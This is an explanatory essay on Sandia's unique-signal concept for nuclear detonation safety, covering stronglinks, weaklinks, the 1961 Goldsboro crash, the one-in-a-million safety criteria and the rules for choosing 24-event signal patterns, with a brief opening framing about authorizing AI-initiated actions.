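# Unique Signals in Nuclear Detonation Safety, and Whether Cryptographic Authorization Can Do the Same for AI-Initiated Actions

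## What a unique signal is and which accidents it guards against

A unique signal is a long sequence of binary events that must reach a safety switch in a nuclear weapon in exactly the right order before the weapon can move any closer to detonation. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety systems of American nuclear weapons, began work on the idea in the early 1970s, after two decades of bomber crashes and fires. The signal expresses a deliberate human decision in a form that fire, impact, lightning or stray voltage is very unlikely to reproduce. Designers of AI systems that can start actions on their own now face a related problem. One candidate solution is the digital signature, which a signer computes from a message with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check. Whether a signature can do for such actions what the unique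 signal does for a weapon depends on exactly what the unique signal does and which accidents it guards against.

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use, and it must never go off at any other time. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The two demands conflict because every safety switch is another part that can fail in wartime, so the armed services resisted some of the early safety devices.

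### A maze with no way back

Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the signal to a path through a maze. At each step the path forks into a branch that continues and a dead end. The maze allows no backtracking, so a single wrong turn ends the attempt. Each choice of branch is an event of type A or type B. The engineers avoid the labels 0 and 1 so that nobody confuses events with digital bits. The required order of events is the pattern. An event's physical form, called its format, can be almost anything, such as a short or long pulse, a push or pull on a cable, or a flash of light.

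Suppose a toy switch has the pattern A, B, B, A. When an A arrives, the switch advances one position. If the next input is another A, where the pattern has a B, the switch goes into lockup, a safe state in which no later input can move it forward. Inputs that are neither A nor B, such as a flicker of voltage too weak to register, leave the switch where it was. Mueller and his co-authors call these "non-events". Real patterns are much longer, often 24 events.

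An accident can produce an A or a B, and a damaged cable may well produce several. The scheme offers protection only because an accident is unlikely to produce the full sequence in order without a single mistake. The events therefore have to be sent separately. If one message carried several steps, an accident that triggered the message would produce all of those steps in the correct order.

The stronglink, at the end of the path, is a rugged mechanical switch that blocks energy from the parts needed for detonation. Its discriminator checks each event as it arrives, usually with a set of steel teeth shaped to match the pattern. The stronglink lets energy through only after the whole pattern has arrived. This step is part of prearming, which must come before the weapon's final arming, fuzing and firing. A correct unique signal therefore removes a barrier to detonation but doesn't detonate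 the weapon by itself.

Safety engineers divide the conditions a weapon may meet into normal and abnormal environments. Normal environments are the expected conditions of storage, transport and use, in which the weapon must remain fully reliable. In an abnormal environment, the weapon no longer has to work, but it must stay safe. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives lightning, submersion, fuel fires and contact with a fallen power line as examples. The unique signal has a function in both environments. It lets the weapon prearm when someone with authority wants that, and it keeps the stronglink shut at all other times.

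### The four principles around it

The unique signal is part of a design philosophy Sandia calls Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. The philosophy starts from isolation, which *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines as "the predictable separation of weapon elements from compatible energy". A barrier encloses the parts needed for detonation, and the space inside it is the exclusion region. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) points out that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless. Some energy has to get in when a detonation is wanted, so the barrier needs a door, which is the stronglink.

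Incompatibility means that the enabling input must be something that accidents do not supply. Wolfgang gives a 440-volt, three-phase supply as an example of a bad choice, because commercial power lines commonly carry it. A designer can look for incompatibility in the kind of energy used or in the information it carries. The unique signal relies on information. Each event in it may use ordinary energy, but the order of the events is unique to the signal.

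No barrier survives every accident, and a long enough fire will weaken any barrier, so the design also relies on inoperability. A weaklink is a part the weapon needs to detonate. It fails permanently under milder conditions than those that would defeat the stronglink or the barrier, so the weapon is already inoperable by the time they fail. The weaklink is often a capacitor made of materials with a low melting point. Wolfgang compares the stronglink and weaklink to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire, where the ice cream melts long before the lock fails.

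Independence, the last of the four, asks for several such safety subsystems that do not fail for the same reasons.

The unique signal has a fairly narrow purpose, which is to guard against accidents that put stray energy on the lines that operate the stronglink. If a crash tears the barrier open or a fire melts the stronglink, even an excellent signal pattern doesn't help, and safety depends on the weaklink having failed first.

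### Goldsboro, 1961

American weapons didn't need such an arrangement for about the first dozen years. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not produce a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material permanently inside. These were easier to maintain, ready for immediate use and able to fit on missiles, but they relied on switches instead of physical separation to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

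On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert developed a fuel leak, went out of control and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. The plane was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, and both fell free. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Investigators from Sandia and Los Alamos spent the following week recovering and examining the parts, and Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) lists what they found.

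| Mechanism | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Came out during the breakup | Came out during the breakup |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped at impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Low-voltage arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | Indicator read "arm"; contacts damaged, apparently never in the armed position |

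The pins should have stopped the sequence at the outset. They were attached to a lanyard that only the crew was supposed to pull from their compartment, but the twisting airframe pulled it instead. After that, Weapon 1's fall produced the same conditions as a deliberate drop, and each device worked as designed. The only thing missing was the 28-volt signal from the aircraft that the arm/safe switch needed.

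Analysts agree on most of the facts of this accident but have argued ever since about what they mean. The 1961 report concluded that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". In 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said that a nuclear explosion had been avoided only because two wires did not cross. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised a nuclear safety department at Sandia, wrote a memo titled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". He counted four safety mechanisms, found that three of them had failed to protect the bomb, and concluded that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) answers readers who thought such fears exaggerated by citing an internal Sandia film, in which one of the laboratory's engineers acknowledges that some could say the bomb worked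 exactly as designed and others that every switch but one had operated.

The disagreement is over how much credit the last switch deserves. It held because nothing happened to put 28 volts on its line, and according to the film, switches of this type operated inadvertently in some thirty other incidents. So although "normal" fairly describes what the switch did that night, it gives little reason for confidence that such a switch would hold in the next crash.

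Weapon 2 has also caused confusion. People at the site first thought a conventional explosion had made its crater, but investigators ruled that out when they found the bomb's components together in the hole. A 1987 Sandia safety review, quoted by Wellerstein, nevertheless states that the explosive detonated and that the breakup pulled the pin from only one of the bombs. The earlier account is more reliable on both points because it rests on an examination of the parts, and Wolfgang also reports that neither bomb's explosive went off. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) states that Weapon 2 had reached the "armed" setting by the time it hit the ground. That goes further than the evidence, because the examination suggested that the impact had turned the indicator and that the contacts had never closed. The archive accepts that this bomb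 was not close to detonation, and makes the more useful point that a crash could disturb the same kind of switch on which Weapon 1 had depended.

### Why an ordinary voltage would not do

The aircraft ran much of its own equipment on a 28-volt supply. In many bombs of the period, the same supply drove a small motor that turned the switch from safe to armed. This was supposed to happen only when the crew operated the control, but Weaver lists other ways it could happen: a loose wire, a short circuit in the aircraft or the weapon, or a crew member bumping the control or playing with it out of boredom.

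A fire makes it relatively easy to get 28 volts across the terminals of a safety device, according to Plummer and Greenwood. Engineers in the 1950s had assumed that solder would melt and leave open circuits, and that a short to ground would simply disable the weapon. They had built large tables of accident probabilities on these assumptions, which had no technical basis. When a new safety group at Sandia began burning and breaking components in the late 1960s, the group found that circuit boards shorted in unforeseen places and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They put the charred specimens in a "burned board room" to show to managers and visiting officials.

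The other devices on the Goldsboro bombs had a different weakness. Pressure switches and timers respond to a fall, and a bomb that drops out of a disintegrating aircraft falls in much the same way as one that a crew releases over a target. Better sensors would not have cured this, because the two falls hardly differ in anything a sensor can measure. What differs is whether somebody meant the bomb to fall. Donnell presents the unique signal as the response to exactly this difficulty: an input that carries human intent and that a crash is extremely unlikely to imitate. (A second signal, tied to launch and flight, later joined it.)

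In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana, struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire. The weapons went from severe cold to intense heat, a combination that, according to Wolfgang, the original designers had not anticipated. Designing from a list of accidents protects only against the accidents on the list, so Sandia's engineers turned to principles that would hold for accidents nobody had thought of.

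### One in a million, and how to divide it

How safe is safe enough? An early Defense Department study had proposed a ceiling of one accidental nuclear explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s several such figures were in circulation, and it was often unclear whether a given number applied to one weapon or to all of them, to a year or to a lifetime. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the matter in a letter. Before a weapon receives its prearm signal, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed

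- one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime, in normal environments;
- one in a million per weapon for each accident or exposure, in abnormal environments.

In Wolfgang's summary of the criteria, a nuclear yield counts if it exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The second limit takes the accident as given. A designer may not argue that crashes are rare and use that rarity to excuse a weaker weapon. (The National Security Archive describes the standard as an annual risk across an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The wording of the letter, as Wolfgang and Weaver both quote it, sets the limits for the individual weapon.)

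The accident record cannot show that a weapon meets such a limit. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 American nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none with any nuclear yield. Even if we treat these as 32 equal trials without a failure, the record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in eleven. It is weaker evidence still because many of the early accidents involved weapons with no nuclear material inserted. Laboratory testing is not a practical alternative. Wolfgang estimates that to verify a failure rate of one in a million for a single device, engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of units, far more than anyone would build for the stockpile.

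The way out is to divide the requirement. Designers put two safety subsystems in series, each with a failure probability in an accident of no more than one in a thousand, a level that engineers have some hope of demonstrating. If both must fail before energy can reach the exclusion region, then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third subsystem, which need not survive an accident, brings the figure for normal environments to one in a billion.

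The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems are independent. Otherwise, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Suppose that whatever defeats the first subsystem is violent enough to defeat the second one time in ten. The joint probability is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times over the limit. Even a rare shared cause can push the probability over the limit. If one accident in 100,000 brings a condition that defeats both subsystems at once, the total is about eleven in a million, even if the subsystems fail independently in all other accidents. Two stronglinks of identical design could come close to this case because they would share any design flaw.

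For that reason a typical weapon has two stronglinks of different mechanical types, each responding to its own pattern. Plummer and Greenwood add that the weaklinks and the way energy passes through should also differ, but concede that limited space has sometimes prevented this. The most obvious shared cause of failure is fire, which heats both stronglinks together. At some temperature, neither can be relied on to meet its one-in-a-thousand figure, and Wolfgang acknowledges that the two figures can then no longer be multiplied. In a fire, the weaklink has to meet the one-in-a-million requirement by failing before the stronglinks do.

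The unique signal is supposed to use almost none of this allowance. Mueller and his colleagues aimed to make an accident much less likely to imitate the signal than to break the hardware that isolates the energy, and Plummer and Greenwood put the chance of accidental generation at far less than one in a million. If the chance is that low, nearly all of a subsystem's one-in-a-thousand allowance is left for mechanical and thermal failures, which engineers can study on a test bench.

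### Safety and security

Mueller and colleagues state that the pattern of a unique signal is usually fixed and unclassified. Publishing the pattern does not weaken its protection against accidents, because the chance that a burning cable will produce a given sequence does not depend on who has read it. Plummer and Greenwood call the stronglink a combination lock, which can mislead on this point, since a combination lock protects nothing once the combination is public.

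A separate device, the permissive action link, keeps out people who lack authority. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) describes it as a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the correct codes. Two codes must be entered at nearly the same time, so that no single person can arm the weapon, and the military usually changes them on a regular schedule. Later versions allow only a limited number of tries. These measures would be pointless if the codes were not secret, whereas the unique signal's pattern does not need to be secret. Changing the pattern regularly would also add little, because its designers choose it for its resistance to accidents and a replacement could easily be worse.

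Both devices lock after wrong inputs, which may be why people confuse them. The unique signal does protect against human carelessness. A crew member who plays with a switch can supply a voltage by accident, but is very unlikely to enter a long, exact sequence without meaning to. The stronglink's designers did not set out to stop a person who knows the pattern and intends to use it. Walske's limits likewise apply to detonations that result from component malfunctions, and they contain no figure for a determined intruder.

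## Why designers chose a sequence over a voltage, a rare waveform or a timed pulse

Someone outside the weapon must be able to operate the stronglink, so a line runs to it from the cockpit or the launch control center. The line passes through ordinary cables and circuit boards, often near others that carry power, so the barrier around the exclusion region can't protect all of it. In *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, Spray and Cooper consider it impractical to keep such lines electrically isolated in a crash or fire. Sandia's engineers therefore assumed that stray electricity would reach the stronglink, and looked for a signal that stray electricity would be very unlikely to reproduce.

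### Sources of stray power

A weapon's own batteries can fire in an accident, as the low-voltage batteries in both Goldsboro bombs did. In *nuclear safety*, a newsletter essay on weapon design, Crawford mentions outside sources of power, including static, lightning and contact with the aircraft's electrical system. Sandia runs a simulator that produces lightning pulses. According to the trade magazine In Compliance, the tests help researchers check computer models of what a direct strike would do to a weapon.

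Designers in the 1950s tried to keep power away from critical circuits by physically separating them from power sources. Plummer and Greenwood describe generous gaps between the paths on circuit boards, and critical cables routed away from one another. This separation protects a circuit only while the parts stay in place. In a fire, solder melts and runs, and insulation chars into a material that may conduct. Donnell reports that in Sandia's later tests, cables, circuit boards and switches let whatever electricity was available on the weapon system spread to the circuits that charge the weapon for firing.

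Much smaller faults can do this too. Parker Jones's 1969 memo, as Weaver summarizes it, mentions several cases in which weapons flew with the arm/safe switch already enabled by shorted wires or human error.

A more recent case, a 2008 fire in a Minuteman III missile silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, shows how hard such faults are to foresee. A maintenance crew investigating a faulty sensor reading found that an unnoticed fire had shorted the sensor's wires five days earlier. Weaver attributes the fire to a combination of a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, a lack of fresh air, a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition, and a great deal of duct tape on the missile's umbilical cables. The heat destroyed those cables but left the warhead and most of the missile unharmed. Just as the damaged wires produced a false sensor reading, damaged wiring could operate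 a safety switch that responds to a simple voltage.

Donnell concludes from the accident record that designers should assume fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, together or one after another, in the worst possible order.

### Unknown and unknowable

An analyst might assume that such a disordered accident is random. In the strict sense that Spray and Cooper use, this would mean that all outcomes are equally likely and independent of one another. The chance of an accidental success would then be easy to calculate. If a switch needs 20 correct choices between two alternatives, the chance is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

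They reject the assumption because the design of the equipment makes some responses to an accident more likely than others. The assignment of wires within a cable, the choice of materials, the layout of a circuit board and the algorithms in a computer all have this effect. Two neighboring pins in a connector, for instance, will usually short together more readily than two at opposite ends, and weapons with the same connector share that tendency. A computer that restarts after a brief loss of power may send the same start-up messages every time. This applies to mild faults as well as crashes, because the Sandia definition of an abnormal environment includes a power supply running slightly outside its specification.

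To measure these biases, engineers would have to design, analyze, test and control in production every component that might put a signal on the line, including equipment that has nothing to do with safety. Spray and Cooper judge that this would be prohibitively expensive even for the initial design, and every later modification would add to the work. They therefore call the biases "unknown and unknowable", meaning that measuring them is impractical rather than physically impossible. Engineers do study in detail how stronglinks and barriers respond, which is feasible because there are few of them.

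Better computing has weakened this argument somewhat. Weaver notes that the laboratories now simulate the mechanical, thermal and electrical behavior of weapons in many kinds of accidents, using far more sophisticated models than earlier designers had. But he also writes that physical tests give insight into complex environments that the models cannot represent accurately. A model of the weapon is also little help in predicting what a modified aircraft will put on its cables ten years later.

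The distinction between "unknowable" and "random" matters a great deal in practice, because randomness is a specific claim about the probabilities, and usually a comforting one. In *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, Cooper warns that improper use of these signals can lead to a "false sense of complacency". A tiny probability calculated from an unjustified assumption of randomness can easily create that complacency.

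Sandia's engineers instead wanted a signal for which a purely random source would be the worst case, so that any tendency toward repeated behavior would make an accidental success less likely. They wanted to achieve this through the signal's design, without assuming anything about the accident.

### Four designs that failed

Spray and Cooper put the four unsuccessful ideas in a separate appendix on pitfalls so that no one would mistake them for guidance. All four look safe if accidents are random.

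In the early 1970s, the engineers considered finding an electrical waveform or digital pattern that no device associated with nuclear weapons had ever used. They would publish it with a warning against designing it into anything else, and the safety switch would respond only to that signal.

The rule would have been very hard to enforce. Designers of equipment that might end up near a weapon can do more or less anything, and the engineers could not identify a pattern that no designer would ever want to use. Even if every designer had obeyed the rule, a damaged circuit might still have produced the waveform. To show that this could not happen, the engineers would have had to analyze, test and control everything in the weapon system, which was the work they were trying to avoid. Analyzing this idea led them toward the unique signal.

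A switch could be designed to operate only when a "start" pulse and a "stop" pulse arrive a precise interval apart. Any other interval might lock it. If the interval had to fall within a window 20 microseconds wide, and stray pulses were equally likely to be separated by any time up to one second, a given pair would have a one in 50,000 chance of matching.

Real intervals come from particular parts, such as a relay that takes a certain time to close and release. If one of those times happened to fall in the window, the one-in-50,000 chance would no longer apply, because the relay would produce the correct interval nearly every time it operated. A tighter tolerance makes such a coincidence less likely, but gives no protection if one occurs. A single check for coincidences wouldn't be enough either, because components change as people modify the weapon system.

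With **parallel inputs**, the switch has several wires and must receive pulses on them in a fixed order. Ten wires with one pulse each allow 3,628,800 orders, so an accident that produced one at random would have less than a one-in-three-million chance of matching the correct order. That is below the one-in-a-million limit for the whole weapon.

Suppose the ten wires lie side by side in a flat cable, in the order the switch requires. A flame moving across the cable could short each wire to a power line in turn and supply all ten pulses in the correct order. Designers could easily arrange the switch's terminals in a safe order, but they would also have to guarantee a safe order in every cable and connector between the operator and the weapon, even as the cables burned.

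A stepper motor turns by a fixed amount when a pulse arrives on the appropriate input line. Spray and Cooper consider a commercial motor with four positions, A, B, C and D, arranged in a circle. Gears connect it to the safety switch so that enabling the switch takes twelve full turns, or 48 steps. The required sequence is A, B, C, D, repeated twelve times.

This design sends its 48 pulses over four lines in a repeating order of A, B, C, D. Any circuit that activates four outputs in rotation, as an ordinary controller for such a motor does, will produce the whole sequence if it runs for long enough. Pcalc, Sandia's worst-case probability for a source in which each event may depend on the one before it, is therefore 1.0. If the pulses were assumed to be random, the design would look far safer than the other three, because there are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to send 48 pulses over four lines.

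Another weakness of the motor is that it doesn't lock after a wrong pulse. It either turns back one step or stays where it is. If a stop prevents it from turning back past the starting point, even a random series will enable the switch after an average of about 4,700 pulses. A noisy circuit could deliver that many quickly.

### One condition is enough

These designs share a flaw that Spray and Cooper call a "single-situation catastrophic vulnerability". One condition, such as a relay with the wrong timing or a cable with its wires in the wrong order, can supply the entire signal without a series of coincidences. The condition may be present in every weapon of a given type for years before an accident reveals it.

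The safety of such a design depends on how many separate things have to go right by accident to produce the correct signal. The number of possible signals is a poor guide to this. The stepper motor has the most possible sequences of the four, but also the simplest way of producing the right one, because only one thing has to go right by accident.

Designers rejected the plain 28-volt signal because a single short circuit could also operate the switch. Fewer kinds of fault could produce a rare waveform or an exactly timed pulse, but one such fault was still enough to operate the switch.

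### Easy events in a difficult order

The unique signal's designers assume that accidents will produce events and do not try to prevent them. An event may even be a pulse at the same 28 volts that operated the old arm/safe switch. Each event alone has the vulnerability that ruled out the four designs. This is tolerable because the protection comes entirely from the order of the events. One event moves the discriminator by only one position, and the next event may have to be of the other type.

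In the toy pattern A, B, B, A, a line that sticks after a short circuit and keeps delivering A matches the first event but causes lockup on the second. A circuit that oscillates between the two types, producing A, B, A, B, fails on the third. A random source does better, with a one in sixteen chance of matching the whole pattern. The predictable behavior that defeated the stepper motor therefore works in favor of safety, at least for these faults.

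The arrangement also removes the need for precision. The safety of the timed-pulse design depended on how narrow the window was. Spray and Cooper explain that a unique signal is equally safe whether the discriminator accepts a narrow or a broad range of pulses as an A, because any pulse it accepts counts as an A, which is right at some positions and wrong at others. This freedom helped engineers meet three practical requirements: a rugged switch that could recognize the signal, a reliable way for people to enter it, and a way to send it over anything from a single wire to a digital network or a push-pull cable.

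Crawford describes the unique signal as a digital message with extra bits added, much like an error-detecting code, so that a stray transient is unlikely to match it. This is a reasonable explanation of why length helps, but the events of a unique signal are sent separately, and a single message containing a rare pattern is close to the forbidden waveform.

Even separate events may be dependent. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988) notes that analysts often neglect this dependence, though it can make accidental generation of the pattern more likely. In *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, Cooper (2002) assumes that nobody can guarantee the independence of events produced by an accident. He describes two defenses, sending the events separately and choosing a pattern that biased and dependent sources are less likely to generate.

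Spray and Cooper say that several years of study turned up no other structure that they could analyze under realistic assumptions about accidents. This is one laboratory's finding, and it doesn't prove that no alternative exists. A sequence also has to be long and irregular enough that a simple rhythm will produce a wrong event before completing it. The stepper motor received a long sequence of separate pulses, but this gave it no protection because the order was so regular. The toy pattern is vulnerable in a similar way. A circuit that changes over after every second pulse produces A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, and if the discriminator starts receiving at the second A, it gets A, B, B, A.

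## How the 24-event pattern is chosen and what its probabilities mean

With 24 events there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible orders. Some are as regular as the toy pattern A, B, B, A, such as all As or alternating As and Bs. The designers needed an order that would stay improbable under biases nobody had measured.

### Twelve of each

Mueller and colleagues start with a bad pattern, 23 As followed by one B. If an accident produces As and Bs with equal probability, and each event is independent of the others, the chance of this pattern is (1/2)²⁴, or about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. But suppose the accident favors A by 23 to 1, perhaps because the wire that delivers an A lies closer to a source of power. The chance is then

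(23/24)²³ × 1/24 ≈ 0.016,

or about one in 64. The bias has raised it by a factor of roughly 260,000.

In an accident, the probability of an A, p, can lie anywhere between zero and one. The designers judge a pattern by the worst value of p because an accident could be that bad, though they don't expect every accident to be.

For a pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs, the chance is p¹²(1 − p)¹², or [p(1 − p)]¹². The product p(1 − p) has a maximum of 1/4, when p is 1/2, so the chance of the whole pattern cannot exceed (1/4)¹², which is again 2⁻²⁴. An accident that produces an A six times in ten has a lower chance of producing the pattern, about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸. A source that produces As and Bs with equal probability is therefore the worst case among all sources with a constant bias.

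A balanced pattern has a small disadvantage, because some equipment tends to produce equal numbers of the two event types. Cooper gives the example of systems that hold a fluctuating signal around its average. There are 2,704,156 sequences with 12 of each type. If an accident produced only these, all equally often, the chance of the correct one would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, about six times the chance if all 24-event sequences were equally likely. This increase is minor compared with the risk from using an unbalanced pattern.

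### When one event leads to the next

Strict alternation also has 12 events of each type, but it would be a very poor choice. Mueller and colleagues imagine an energized wire swinging between two others, one of which produces an A and the other a B. Once the wire touches the first, its swinging is certain to produce the rest of the pattern. The limit of 2⁻²⁴ doesn't apply here because it holds only when the events are independent.

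The designers therefore allowed each event to depend on the one before it. An accident now has one probability of producing an A after an A, and another of producing an A after a B. Either can take any value. The worst case again occurs when the accident's probabilities match the proportions in the pattern, and the result is Pcalc. Let a be the number of times an A follows an A in the pattern, b the number of times a B follows an A, c the number of times an A follows a B, and d the number of times a B follows a B. Then

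Pcalc = (a/(a+b))ᵃ × (b/(a+b))ᵇ × (c/(c+d))ᶜ × (d/(c+d))ᵈ.

Cooper illustrates the calculation with a made-up pattern called E (the spaces only make it easier to read):

ABAAAB BAAABB BBABAA BABBBA

Its 24 events form 23 overlapping pairs: five AA, six AB, six BA and six BB. Hence

Pcalc = (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in eight million. For strict alternation, B always follows A and A always follows B, so Pcalc is 1.

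E's figure is about twice 2⁻²⁴, almost entirely because the formula, by convention, takes the first event as having already happened. If we include that event with a probability of 1/2, the result is about 6.2 × 10⁻⁸, within 5 per cent of 2⁻²⁴. In a pattern with such evenly matched pairs, dependence on the previous event barely raises the chance that an accident will produce the pattern.

The 24 events in E form 23 consecutive pairs, which can't be split equally among the four kinds of pair, so their counts are as close to equal as possible. No pattern can balance both pairs and single events perfectly, because balancing pairs requires an odd number of events and balancing single events requires an even number. Sandia uses a multiple of four events and accepts that one kind of pair will occur one time fewer than the others.

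Pcalc does not account for regularities that span more than two events. The sequence A, B, B, A repeated six times has 12 of each event type and the same balance of pairs as E, so its Pcalc is also 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Yet a circuit that switches between A and B after every second pulse will produce it without a mistake, because any two neighboring events determine the next one. Extending the formula to allow dependence on the previous two events raises this pattern's worst-case probability to 1, but raises E's only to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

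Designers could also balance groups of three, four or five events, but Cooper reports that they don't try to balance even groups of three. Events can depend on each other in many ways besides a link between neighbors, and each further level of balance tends to make a pattern easier to generate by simple computation. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat Pcalc as a way to compare patterns and warn against reading it as the actual probability in an accident.

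To allow for the other forms of dependence, Cooper uses what he calls a "rough guide". He reduces the exponent by a third, which amounts to raising Pcalc to the power 2/3. For E this gives

(1.2 × 10⁻⁷)^(2/3) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or one in 40,000, which is 200 times higher than Pcalc. His justification is brief. Earlier work on several kinds of dependence had found this limit appropriate, and he applies it to compare possible designs, with an explicit caution about its absolute accuracy. The allowance matters all the same. Pcalc is below Plummer and Greenwood's ceiling of one in a million by a factor of eight, but Cooper's upper figure is 25 times above it.

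### Why not four types of event?

More types of event would allow a shorter signal. Four events, each with four possible types, can form 4⁴ or 256 patterns, the same number as eight events with two possible types. If all patterns are equally likely, each has a 1/256 chance of arising by accident.

Cooper compares the two when each event may depend on the one before. In the four-event pattern A, B, C, D, the worst accident always produces B after A, C after B and D after C. Only the first event is left to chance, so the probability is 1/4. For the eight-event pattern A, B, B, B, A, B, A, A, no such rule exists, because each type is sometimes followed by an A and sometimes by a B. The worst case is

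1/2 × 1/3 × (2/3)² × (1/2)⁴ = 1/216,

which is 54 times lower. (The printed expression omits the square, though the answer is correct.)

The difference is greater for patterns of a realistic length. Cooper also gives patterns of two, three and four event types that are about equally hard for a random source to produce. His general formula gives these worst-case probabilities:

| Pattern | Random events | Each event depends on the previous one | Each event depends on the previous two |
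|---|---|---|---|
| 24 events of two types (E) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 events of three types | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12 events of four types | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

In the 12-event pattern, no pair of neighboring events repeats before the end, so each pair determines the next event, and the first two events determine all the rest. Two event types allow only four possible pairs, so pairs must recur in a long pattern. Designers can then choose an order in which each pair is sometimes followed by an A and sometimes by a B, as in E.

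The case for two types rests on accounting for this longer dependence. Curt Mueller's earlier calculation, from the late 1980s, considered only the previous event. As Cooper describes it, the number of events needed for a given Pcalc fell as the number of types increased to four, then rose. Mueller and colleagues also argue for two types on mechanical grounds, because extra types would have shortened the signal only slightly and made the discriminator more complicated.

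### Runs, repeats and resemblance

Balance still leaves a great many regular patterns, so the designers added rules drawn from experience of how equipment fails. A single pattern should have

- no run of more than four events of the same type, and at least one A and one B standing alone;
- different numbers of single As and single Bs, of double As and double Bs, and so on;
- no string of about six events that occurs again elsewhere, either unchanged or with As and Bs swapped;
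- no string of about eight events that occurs again in reverse, including with As and Bs swapped;
- no marked rhythm, and no symmetry from end to end.

The limit on runs reflects Mueller and colleagues' observation that natural processes tend to continue once they have begun. They considered a limit of three, but it would have made the other rules too hard to satisfy. The rule on repeats guards against an accident that produces part of the pattern by chance and then repeats itself. E, for example, would fail this rule because the string B, A, A, A, B, B occurs in it twice.

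The two stronglinks in a weapon respond to different patterns, so further rules govern how the two patterns relate. If they were identical, an accident that produced one would have produced both, and the stronglinks would no longer be independent. Close resemblance would also weaken that independence, though less severely. Under Cooper's criteria, the two patterns should share no string of about nine events, and no string of about five events in the same positions. They should also agree in between 9 and 15 of the 24 positions. The lower limit rules out patterns that differ too much, because two patterns that disagree in every position are exact opposites, and a circuit that swaps the two types of event will turn one into the other.

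These rules also apply across weapon designs, because one ship or aircraft may carry several. Sandia therefore avoids using the same pattern for the crew's signal in one weapon and the launch-and-flight signal in another.

The rules eliminate nearly all of the 16.8 million possible patterns. About 2.7 million have 12 events of each type. *Unique Signal Mathematical Analysis Task Group FY03 Status Report* (Cooper, Johnston and colleagues, 2003) describes a computer search of all 24-event patterns, which found 356 that satisfied six rules on length, balance, runs and repeats. In an earlier report, Cooper says that several dozen patterns pass the initial screening, which includes some rules left out of the 2003 search. Fewer than two dozen remain usable once the restrictions on pairs apply.

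When Cooper and colleagues checked the patterns in actual use, none met every goal for a single pattern, so in practice a pattern could miss some goals and still enter service. Most of the failures involved strings that recurred in reverse or with the types swapped. A separate part of the study compared 12 patterns, seven in use and five newly proposed, and was stricter than Cooper's list because it also counted reversed strings. Only 9 of the 66 possible pairs stayed within every limit. The study found no significant safety problem among the existing patterns. Anna Johnston, the mathematician who ran the search, concluded that either better patterns existed or the goals could be improved, and acknowledged that she didn't know all the reasons behind the goals.

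### A pattern that looks random

Designers also use general tests of randomness. A random arrangement of 12 As and 12 Bs should have about 13 runs, or unbroken strings of one type. E has 13, and strict alternation has 24. Another test pairs the first A with the first B, the second A with the second B, and so on, then adds up the distances between them. Alternation scores 12, the minimum, and 12 As followed by 12 Bs score 144. Designers aim for a score of roughly 20 to 60. Other tests compare a pattern with shifted copies of itself, or measure how evenly the different pairs and triples occur.

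Cooper constructed a pattern called F, for "failing", to show the limits of such tests:

ABAAAA BAABAB BAABBB BBAABB

F has 12 events of each type and the same Pcalc as E. It has 12 runs, as Cooper says modern patterns do, and its distance score is 62, just above the desired range. By these measures, it is about as good as the patterns Sandia uses.

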